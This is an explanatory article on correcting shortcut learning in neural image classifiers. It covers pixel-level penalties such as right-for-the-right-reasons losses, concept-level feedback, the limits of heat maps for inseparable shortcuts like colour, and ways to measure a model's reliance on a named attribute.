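# Concept-Level Corrections to Neural Networks: Forbidding a Model to Rely on an Attribute

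## Shortcuts, explanations and the idea of correcting a model through its reasons

Concept-level correction is a group of machine learning methods for changing the reasons behind a neural network's predictions. A person names an attribute, such as a colour or a kind of background, and further training or a change to the network's internals should then stop the network from relying on it. The methods come from explainable AI, which studies why a trained model produced a given output. They address a common fault in which a network can get most answers right by using an attribute that should not affect the decision.

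*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) gives a small example. A classifier has to identify which computer-generated scenes of several objects contain both a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images of that class, every large cube is grey. A rule that relies on grey fits the training images and labels as well as the intended rule does, so training does not penalise a network for using it.

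Grey is a *shortcut* here, an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces shortcuts to two origins. Some correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Whether an attribute is a valid reason also depends on the task. Someone sorting photographs by habitat would want the model to rely on the water rather than the bird. A person therefore has to decide which attributes a model may use, because the data alone does not determine this.

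Neural networks readily take shortcuts. Ordinary training rewards agreement with the labels, and the label "waterbird" doesn't specify what makes a bird a waterbird. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the usual explanation, simplicity bias: when several attributes predict the label, a network tends to settle on one that is easy to fit, such as a background texture or a colour cast. The shortcut may also be the better predictor within the training data if the valid evidence is noisy and the shortcut is clean.

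### Why ordinary accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers normally hold back some data as a validation set, for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set, for the final score. If both sets come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same shortcut, and a model that relies on it scores well on both. Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the grey-cube data, and it scored 99.55% on validation scenes with the same regularities but 70.34% on test scenes that broke them. A test set in which the shortcut no longer goes together with the label is called an *unconfounded test set*.

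Researchers call this kind of success "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' faces. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example in an older type of image classifier (not a neural network) that had excellent test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs, had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier had come to rely on the tag. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

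Medical data have the same problem, with higher stakes. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites an earlier finding that a model could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. That model was relying on something other than the patients' speech.

A second way to expose a shortcut is to measure accuracy separately for each group of examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the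 combination of label and shortcut attribute where the model does worst. The average was high because the groups that contradict the shortcut were rare.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing which attribute to split by and having enough images in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with scarce data and a very strong shortcut, as a hospital might have to, and found that their validation set had too few rare-group images to choose reliably between models.

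### From pixels to concepts

A neural network turns an image into a prediction through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The layers between the image and the final output are the *hidden layers*, and the numbers they produce are their activations. A *gradient* measures how much an output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights so that its errors shrink. Gradients can also be calculated for the image itself, which gives a kind of explanation by showing how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel.

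Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers. For a picture and a class such as "dog", they computed how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and displayed the result as an image with the influential pixels bright. This image is a *heat map* (also called a saliency map or attribution map), an explanation that scores each pixel or region by its importance for a prediction. Later methods calculate the scores differently, and some use coarse regions taken from a late hidden layer, but they also produce heat maps.

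A heat map is nearly ideal for the source tag on the horse pictures, because a person who sees the bright patch in the corner knows something is wrong. It is much less useful for the grey cube, because the bright patch sits on the cube and would also sit there if the network were using the cube's shape and size. Stammer and colleagues compare such maps to a child who points at something but cannot put the reason into words.

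People may also misread heat maps when the location does contain the answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They showed heat maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been to the model. The workers ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study covered only two kinds of heat map, so it does not show that all kinds mislead people. The grey cube is a worse problem because even a perfect reader could not get the answer from a perfect map.

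The map does not contain *concepts*, which are properties that people can name, such as "grey", "cube" or "beach background". Two constructions represent concepts in a form that a person can inspect and change.

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. In a toy example from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), one score gives the probability that a picture contains a red object, and the model uses such scores to choose between "apple" and "pear". In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues applied the design to knee X-rays, grading arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that one score and the grade updates. The training images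 need concept labels as well as final labels. Koh and colleagues also warn that such edits mean little if the concept scores are inaccurate.

A *concept direction* can be found in an ordinary network after training. Kim and colleagues ran pictures of striped things and random pictures through a network, and found the direction in a hidden layer that separates the two sets of activations. Moving a zebra picture's activations slightly along that direction shows whether more "stripedness" raises the score for "zebra". The method requires no retraining, and in one case 30 pictures per concept were enough.

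The same work contains an early request for concept-level correction. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease and found that, when predicting the mild grade, it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that concept less weight for mild cases. Their method could measure the model's reliance on the concept but offered no way to correct it.

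### Correcting the explanation

*Explanatory interactive learning* provides such a way. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed it as an extension of active learning, in which a model asks a person to label selected examples. In their version the model also has to show its reasons, and the person can correct those too. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the loop into four steps:

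1. Select. The procedure picks an example, at random or because it looks informative.
2. Explain. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method produces, say, a heat map for that prediction.
3. Obtain. A person checks the label and the explanation and corrects whichever is wrong.
4. Revise. Training continues with the correction included, and the loop starts again until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

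The important case is when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose it classifies a scene correctly because of the grey cube. Its prediction already matches the label, so only a correction to its explanation would provide new information.

There are two common ways to turn that correction into training. Teso and Kersting used counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the irrelevant part randomised or replaced and the label unchanged, so that the irrelevant part no longer predicts the label. Shortly before, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had introduced the alternative, a penalty added to the training objective that grows when the prediction is sensitive to inputs a person has marked as irrelevant. Relying on those inputs then increases the loss, so the network does better by predicting the same labels from other inputs. One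 can also reward the right reason, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that people often find the wrong reason easier to identify, and that rewarding good evidence does not necessarily stop the network from also using bad evidence.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the loop to a real problem, the detection of leaf-spot disease in sugar beet. Their network reached 99% accuracy on images that record many wavelengths of light, which seemed too good for a hard task. Heat maps showed that it was relying on the agar, the gel on which the leaf samples lay. The researchers marked the background as irrelevant and retrained the network with a penalty for relying on it. Accuracy on the original kind of data fell to 95%. They then replaced the background in the test images with average values, so that the network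 could no longer use it as a shortcut. With averages taken over whole images, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than chance, and the corrected one 82%. With averages taken over the background only, the gain was smaller, from 81% to 87%. The correction worked, but its measured benefit depends a good deal on how one removes the shortcut from the test images.

### Marking pixels or naming a concept

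The agar correction was *pixel-level feedback*, which marks the regions of an image that the model should or should not use. This is still the usual form of correction. All six methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared took their corrections as masks over the image. A current example, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), converts the boxes that annotators draw around abnormalities in medical images into masks for the heat map, one mask per abnormality. It applies the correction to the strongest part of the heat map rather than requiring the heat map to fill the box, which would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue.

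*Concept-level feedback* names a concept that the model should or should not use, wherever it appears. In the opening example, the rule is, in the words of Stammer and colleagues, "never focus on the color to make your decision". A mask cannot express this rule because any mask that covers the grey also covers the cube, which the network needs. The rule also applies to every image, whereas someone has to draw or generate a separate mask for each one.

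With a mask, a person can mark a strange patch in an image without knowing what it is, and any network that yields a heat map can take the correction. A rule such as "never use grey", however, has an effect only if something in the model corresponds to grey and the training procedure can act on it. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. It criticises the division into foreground and background as too coarse, and uses models that handle both images and text to produce guidance maps for particular concepts. These maps are finer than a single mask, but they still guide the model by marking regions of the image.

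### The order of the work

Any correction starts with finding the attribute, which is often the hard part. Sometimes an expert suspects it, as with the sugar beet. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the search by grouping similar heat maps. Their tool separated four strategies for recognising horses, two of which relied on the source tag. It also showed that a neural network was identifying aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which manual inspection of the heat maps had missed. When Delzer and Bender tried the same tool on harder cases, it performed poorly on complex attributes and very small groups.

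Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search among concept directions instead. For images that a model gets wrong, they compute which directions a small corrective step would switch on or off, on the theory that a missing or misleading shortcut explains many of the errors. Suppressing the highest-ranked directions raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 17.9 percentage points without any retraining. On photographs of faces, where gender was the known shortcut for hair colour, the directions they found only partly matched gender.

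The next choice is the level of feedback, which depends on whether the shortcut occupies its own region of the image. How to enforce the correction then depends on the model. The correction can act on the symbolic description in a network that first produces one, or on the concept layer in a concept bottleneck model. In an ordinary network, there may be only a direction in a hidden layer to act on.

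The last step is to test the correction, and a cleaner heat map is not enough for that. Schramowski and colleagues also applied their penalty to a network that had learned the source tag on the horse photographs. Afterwards the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy had dropped from 78% to 73%. Because the test photographs came from the same collection, the accuracy figure alone cannot show how much of the drop came from no longer using the tag and how much, if any, came from losing real skill.

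## When pixel-level feedback is enough and when it misses the shortcut

Correction through heat maps can fail in two ways. The heat map may not show which concept the model learned, so the person looking at it misses the fault. A mask may also fail to correct a known fault. For example, a developer can find out from an unconfounded test set that a network relies on colour and still have no useful pixels to mark. Someone who already knows that a photographer's tag is irrelevant can mask it without looking at a heat map.

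Whether a mask can work depends mostly on where the shortcut is. A *separable shortcut* occupies different pixels from the valid evidence, so a mask can cover one without the other. The source tag on the horse photographs and the agar around the sugar beet leaves are both separable. The grey of the cube is inseparable, as is a tint or a change of brightness across a whole photograph. Stammer and colleagues list five earlier image data sets with known shortcuts, and the shortcut is separable in four of them, so the good record of masks comes largely from cases that suit them.

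### The penalty on forbidden pixels

The usual starting point is still the penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced. Their "right for the right reasons" loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss, which shrinks as the network gives more probability to the correct classes. The index *n* runs over the images and *k* over the classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class *k*.

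The second term contains the correction. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input *d* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log probabilities over the classes responds to a small change in that input. Squaring makes positive and negative responses count alike, and multiplying by the mask drops every input that nobody marked. An image without a mask adds nothing to this term. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets how much weight the correction gets relative to fitting the labels.

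The third term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$ that has nothing to do with the mask.

Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients on pixels marked as irrelevant because nobody knows how large the gradients on relevant pixels should be. When a model is confident about an image, even its gradients on relevant pixels should often be small. The researchers also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since hand-drawn masks may be imprecise.

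Choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy does not work well, because a validation set with the same shortcut favors a weak correction. Ross and colleagues advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with much larger values the correction outweighed the labels and the network's predictions were no better than guesses.

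They tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An uncorrected network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the squares masked, test accuracy returned to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary digits. In a simpler task with two competing rules, masks on only 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included some of the masked images.

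### Two models with the same heat map

This loss fails on an inseparable shortcut, and an example with three-pixel images shows why. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so positive numbers are light and negative numbers are dark. Pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ form the object, and $x_3$ is the background. The colour evidence is the object's average shade, $c=(x_1+x_2)/2$, and the shape evidence is the contrast across it, $s=(x_1-x_2)/2$. In every training image, $x_2$ is 0, while $x_1$ is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Shape and colour are therefore always equal, at ½ for a positive image and −½ for a negative one.

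Model A outputs *s*, the valid evidence. Model B outputs *c*, the shortcut. The three terms of the loss compare as follows:

- The outputs of A and B are identical on every training image, so the task loss is the same.
- Neither output depends on $x_3$. With the background masked, the penalty is exactly zero for both models, whatever the value of $\lambda_1$.
- The weights on the three pixels are ½, −½ and 0 for A, and ½, ½ and 0 for B. Their squares add up to ½ in both cases, so weight decay is the same too.

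The total loss is therefore the same for A and B. But on a new image with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, A outputs −½ and B outputs ½, so they predict opposite classes.

The heat maps don't help with the diagnosis either. Each model responds equally strongly to the two object pixels and not at all to the background, so a map of absolute gradients is the same for A and B. A signed map would differ at $x_2$, but the penalty squares the gradients, which removes their signs, and few people could recognise "colour" in a pattern of pluses and minuses across a photograph with thousands of pixels. Masking the object as well would not separate the models, because the penalty would then be equal and positive for both. A network could reduce it only by responding less to the object, which would also weaken its response to the valid evidence.

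The argument also holds for larger images and more complex models. Any two models that depend only on the object's pixels and agree on the training images have the same task loss and no penalty outside the object. Other influences on training then determine which model is learned, and simplicity bias will often favour the one that uses colour. In the toy example, weight decay slightly favours an even blend of A and B, which outputs $x_1/2$. This blend still relies partly on colour and gives no clear answer for the new image.

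A finer mask could mark the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. This works if the shortcut is confined to one of them. But grey depends on how all three values relate, and they also carry the shape, so forbidding all of them leaves nothing to classify. Stammer and colleagues call a penalty on colour channels "non-trivial and inconvenient" for this kind of problem. A blunter alternative is to convert every image to greyscale before training. That also removes colour where it is valid evidence, and colours that differ in brightness remain distinguishable as shades of grey.

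The other solution is to recolour the training images and keep their labels. In the toy example, adding the image $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ with its correct negative label gives model B an error that A does not make, so the first term of the loss now separates them. This requires changing the colour and nothing else, which is easy for a digit on a black background but much harder for the tint that a particular hospital's scanner leaves on its images. It also requires knowing that colour is the problem, which means the person has already identified the concept and is using the edited images to enforce a concept-level rule.

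### Color-MNIST

A well-known early example is Color-MNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in the training images and the test images shuffle or invert the pairing. Stammer and colleagues reported that a simple network reached 100% accuracy in training and 23% on the test. In one example, the network classified a zero as a nine when the zero was printed in the colour of the training nines. The heat map they showed for this image lay on the digit, as it should. They described the network as "wrong for the right reason", and a person reviewing the map would have found no region to mark as irrelevant.

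Shortly before that, *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tested the same penalties on Decoy MNIST and on a version of Color-MNIST with inverted colours. This is close to a controlled comparison between a separable and an inseparable shortcut, because the digits and the methods are the same. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST, test accuracy | Color-MNIST, test accuracy |
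|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Squared-gradient penalty, from Ross and colleagues | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients, another gradient-based penalty | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| Contextual decomposition, from Rieger and colleagues | 97.2% | 31.0% |

The squared-gradient penalty did best on the corner squares and made no difference on the colours. Expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. This is much like penalising the whole object in the toy example. Adding a penalty on differences between the three colour channels did not get the network above chance.

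Contextual decomposition splits a network's output into the contributions of a chosen group of pixels and of everything else. Rieger and colleagues used it to penalise the contributions of single pixels. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so the penalty discourages the use of colour while leaving the network free to use pixels in combination. This is a clever way to express a rule about colour in terms of pixels, and it was the only penalty that beat guessing, but the network still misclassified more than two thirds of the test digits. The approach also depends on someone noticing this difference between colour and shape in the task, and it would not work for many colours and textures in photographs.

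Color-MNIST is weak evidence of how difficult colour shortcuts are today. The images are tiny, and Rieger and colleagues point out that reducing them to one channel would solve the task. The dataset is useful because it isolated the problem. Only the place of the shortcut changed between the two columns, and the standard correction went from nearly perfect to useless.

### When heat maps mislead about reliance

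In the Color-MNIST case, the heat map showed the correct location but gave no information about colour. There is also evidence that heat maps can misrepresent a network's reliance on a feature that does have its own location. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. In the third condition, the training images had no watermarks.

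The networks from the confounded condition took the shortcut. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 on test images with the same pattern to 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks from the balanced condition scored about 0.89 on both. If heat maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should have stood out much more for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

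Clark and colleagues applied five heat-map methods, which hardly distinguished networks trained in the confounded condition from those trained in the balanced one. They compared the average importance of pixels in the watermark area with the average over the whole image. Under all three training conditions, the ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced condition explained 2% or 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without any watermarks. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

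Because the watermark always sat in the same place, its absence was as informative as its presence, and a confounded network could predict "cat" from the empty spot. But the heat maps showed no more than average importance there.

In a second experiment, with an inseparable shortcut, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these images dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer correlated with the class. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, with no notable difference between networks that had learned the shortcut and those that had not. Only deconvolution, one of the older methods, gave a different pattern for networks that had learned the shortcut.

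The study used five methods at their default settings and ignored the signs of the scores, so other heat maps might do better. A network in the balanced condition may also have a good reason to respond to the watermark, since it has to recognize the animal underneath. That possibility makes diagnosis harder, because a bright patch on a watermark could indicate either a harmful shortcut or a harmless adjustment. Clark and colleagues cite the source tag on the horse photographs as a famous discovery that should be re-examined. But Lapuschkin and colleagues had evidence beyond the heat map, because the predictions changed when they cut the tag out and pasted it elsewhere.

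Heat maps are more useful when combined across many images. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a shortcut may affect only a few images and may appear in different places within them, so nobody spots it by looking at maps one at a time. Their method uses a segmentation model to divide each image into named parts, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark", then averages the heat map within each part and across many images. In one example, the watermark had a mean score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane.

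Given the cat and dog experiment, a high score for a watermark is weak evidence on its own, since the watermark might score high for any network. Comparing two networks on the same images is more convincing, because whatever stands out in the image stands out for both. Hinns and Martens made this comparison with photographs of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on a rock wall. They trained one network on the biased photographs and another on a mixture that included people climbing, diving and fishing elsewhere. For the second network, the person mattered more in all three classes, and segments such as rock and water generally mattered less. The table can identify a background shortcut this way, but it has no row for "grey" because each row stands for a region of the image.

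### Changing the heat map without changing the model

If heat maps are a loose guide to reliance, then training a network to produce better ones may improve the maps more than the network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this directly. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the item in front. There were ten classes of clothing and three types of shortcut:

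- a coloured square in the upper left corner;
- the kind of background photograph;
- a colour cast over the whole image.

In each case, the shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set kept the same proportion, and another assigned the shortcut at random, so it matched the label in only 10% of images.

The correction always used the same mask, which marks the outline of the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four ways of turning that mask into an extra loss. In the formulas, *f* is the network, *x* the image, *y* its label, *E* the object mask and ξ the heat map for the correct class, scaled so that its pixel values sum to one.

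- Sufficiency makes a copy of the image, $x_e$, that keeps the object and has average background everywhere else, and trains the network to label it correctly: $\text{CrossEntropy}(f(x_e),y)$.
- Uncertainty makes a copy, $x_u$, that hides the object, and pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes: $\text{KL}(f(x_u),\text{uniform})$. A circle covers the object, because a hole in the shape of a shoe would give the answer away.
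- Invariance adds up the importance that falls outside the object: $\lVert \xi\odot(1-E)\rVert_1$. This is a close relative of the penalty from Ross and colleagues.
- Alignment rewards a heat map that matches the object mask: $1-\cos(\xi,E)$.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images that the network trains on. Invariance and alignment change only what its heat map should look like.

Sufficiency, the foreground-only training, raised accuracy on the randomised test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the losses that constrain the heat map raised it by at most 1.6 points. But those losses moved up to 14 points more of the heat map's importance onto the clothing, and sufficiency moved much less. A developer who judged the methods by their heat maps would therefore have picked the ones that improved accuracy less.

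Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on the object alone and on the shortcut alone. The difference between the two accuracies measures how strongly a network relies on the object over the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted this difference towards the object most reliably, both for the corner square and for strongly matched backgrounds. The heat-map losses gave smaller and less regular shifts. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often reduced accuracy on the object alone as well. Combining all four losses did not combine their benefits, and it often greatly reduced accuracy on the test set that kept the shortcut. Some drop is expected there, because using the shortcut improves accuracy on that test set.

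One plausible reason for the gap is how the heat map is scaled. Invariance penalises the share of importance outside the object, which a network can lower by becoming more sensitive to the clothing while staying just as sensitive to the corner square. A further test is consistent with this. Dembinsky and colleagues altered pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded whether the predictions changed in the same order. For the strongest corner-square shortcut, the combined loss improved accuracy, reliance on the object and the look of the heat maps, but it made the maps less accurate as a ranking of the pixels that mattered. The heat maps had shifted towards the object more than the network's actual reliance had.

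The colour cast was the hardest of the three shortcuts, for the reason shown in the toy example. Cutting away the background removes the corner square and most of what identifies the background photograph, but it leaves the tint on the clothing. The foreground-only copy therefore still contains the shortcut, and a network can keep using it without a higher loss. Constraining the heat map has the same weakness, since the tinted pixels of the object lie inside the permitted area. The gains from sufficiency were weaker and less regular here. The heat-map losses were more competitive, but their gains were also small.

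Some caution is needed with the exact numbers. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each loss by its accuracy on the randomised test set, which a developer facing a real shortcut would often not have. The reported gains are therefore probably somewhat too high for every method. The images are synthetic, the detailed results come from one standard type of image network trained from scratch, and the heat-map losses used plain gradients. A second network, a pretrained vision transformer, had less room to improve but showed the same overall pattern.

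Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, also use heat maps to edit images, but for a different purpose. They find the regions whose removal pushes a prediction towards a rival class, for instance from "goose" to "coot", fill those regions with neutral content, and train on the edited images under the original label. With one widely used pretrained model, they report gains of 5.7% on standard photographs and 18.0% on drawings and other renditions. Nobody specifies which evidence is invalid. The method trains the network to classify images without the cue it relies on most, whether that is a shortcut or the bird's head, so it cannot replace an instruction to ignore a particular attribute.

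### Stronger penalties and better masks

Pixel-level methods for separable shortcuts keep improving, and a fair comparison with concept-level feedback should use the good ones. In a popular collection of skin cancer images, a realistic example, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by their colour and penalised their contribution. On test images without patches, the network's score for ranking malignant above benign cases, on the same scale as the cat and dog scores, rose from 0.87 to 0.89. The squared-gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75, although memory limits had prevented a proper search for its best settings. Leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.88. So the masks worked, but they were hardly necessary when there were enough clean images, and the choice of penalty mattered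 more than which pixels were penalised.

Part of the trouble with the original penalty is that it checks the gradient only at the training images themselves. Suppose a network's response to the square in Decoy MNIST is flat near every shade that occurs in training and steep in between. The gradient at each training image is then close to zero and so is the penalty, but changing the square from one shade to another still changes the answer. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, close this gap by penalising the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the image:

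$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

The mask *m* marks the irrelevant pixels, as *A* did before. The symbol ξ is a change to the image, and multiplying it by *m* confines the change to the marked pixels. If the largest gradient in the neighbourhood is small, no change of size up to ϵ to those pixels can move the output much. The penalty therefore limits how much the output changes when the shortcut changes, as the correction was meant to do.

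Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations: trying random changes, following gradients to search for a bad change, and computing an upper bound. Across synthetic and real data sets, their approach cut test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods, or about 6 points of accuracy on average. It still worked when only a fifth of the training examples had masks. Dembinsky and colleagues did not include this kind of penalty, so their result for plain gradients may understate how well constraining explanations can work when the shortcut is a corner square.

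The stronger penalty still cannot help when the shortcut is the object's colour. In the toy example, models A and B do not depend on the background, so their gradients with respect to the background pixels are zero throughout the neighbourhood, and the stronger penalty is also zero for both models.

The other practical obstacle is drawing masks by hand. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* instead produces masks from words, which partly combines pixel-level and concept-level feedback. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a second model finds the matching regions in each picture. Concepts found in too few pictures are discarded, which left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The method merges the regions for each image into one mask *S* and fine-tunes a pretrained vision transformer on just 1,500 images. One part of the loss raises the heat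 map's values inside the mask by averaging −log Φ over those pixels, where Φ is a pixel's importance from 0 to 1. Another part lowers the values outside the mask by averaging −log(1 − Φ). A third penalizes departures from the network's own predictions, because without it the heat maps come to match the masks but accuracy falls.

The results support guiding heat maps. A standard vision transformer's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because earlier models failed on them, and from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. Classes that were not in the fine-tuning data gained about as much as those that were. Without the part of the loss that suppresses importance outside the mask, the gain on ImageNet-A shrank by about three fifths, which suggests that much of the benefit came from relying less on backgrounds.

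These gains are much larger than the 1.6 points from heat-map losses in the clothing experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. This one starts from a large pretrained network, uses a different kind of heat map, and tests on photographs where backgrounds are only one of several difficulties. This study does not show that heat-map losses remove a specific, strong shortcut.

Most of the improvement came from separating the object from its surroundings rather than from the concepts. When outlines of the whole object replaced the concept masks, the same transformer still reached 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 41.7% on ObjectNet. The concept masks had a clearer advantage on ordinary test photographs, where they raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.6%, while the outlines lowered it to 80.3%.

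A language model that chooses the concepts also determines which evidence counts as valid. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* treats it as an advantage that a mask can include useful context, such as water for a duck, but water is the shortcut in the Waterbirds data. The automatic procedure also has trouble with very small parts and with specialised fields such as medical imaging, where a person would need to supply the concepts.

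Even a carefully chosen list helps only with concepts that have an outline, such as a beak. For "grey", a segmentation model can at best return the outline of the grey cube.

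## Measuring whether a model relies on a named attribute

A developer who suspects that a network relies on an attribute such as grey has to measure that reliance before a correction, to confirm the fault, and again afterwards, to see whether it has gone. Heat maps measure this poorly, because training can move a map onto the right object while hardly changing the predictions. It is better to test the predictions directly, or to search inside the network for a direction that corresponds to the attribute.

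### Accuracy where the shortcut no longer works

The simplest test is to measure the model's accuracy on a labelled, unconfounded test set. The drop from its ordinary score, 29 points for the grey-cube network, estimates how much of the accuracy depended on the shortcut.

Such a test set may be impossible to build. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, studied a network that predicts age from brain scans. For each of eight attributes, they wanted a test set in which that attribute was unrelated to age, but they could build only six. Employment status was one of the failures, because the youngest age bands contained no retired people.

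A drop can also have other causes, for instance if the unconfounded images are harder. Rane and colleagues therefore compared each of their six sets with a control set that had the same size and age distribution but kept the natural correlation.

A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a model relies little on the attribute, either. In a second experiment, on skin cancer, the same researchers inserted a microscope-lens artefact into 40% of the melanoma images. The network trained on them was only about 1.3 percentage points more accurate on test images with the artefact than on clean ones. A network may use the artefact on many images where the valid evidence would have led to the same answer, and this reliance does not change its accuracy.

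Worst-group accuracy shows when errors are concentrated in one group. On the face photographs Vitry and colleagues used, a standard network scored 95.3% overall and 81.3% on the worse of the two classes, but 43.4% on the worst combination of hair colour and gender.

That last figure is imprecise because the test images included only 180 blond men, compared with 9,767 women who were not blond. At an accuracy near 43%, the sampling error for 180 images is about 7 points either way, so a correction that seems to gain 5 points may have gained nothing. A group can also score low because it is rare or difficult, even if the model does not rely on the attribute that defines it.

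### Changing only the attribute

The *swap test* changes only the forbidden attribute of an input and records whether the prediction changes. It compares the model's predictions before and after the edit, so it needs neither labels nor an unconfounded test set, but it requires a way to edit the attribute without changing anything else.

Suppose a developer recolours the large cube in 1,000 scenes, turning grey cubes blue in half of them and blue cubes grey in the other half. The prediction changes in 120 scenes, so the flip rate is *p* = 120/1,000 = 12%. Its standard error is

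$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{1000}}\approx0.010,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 12% plus or minus 2 points.

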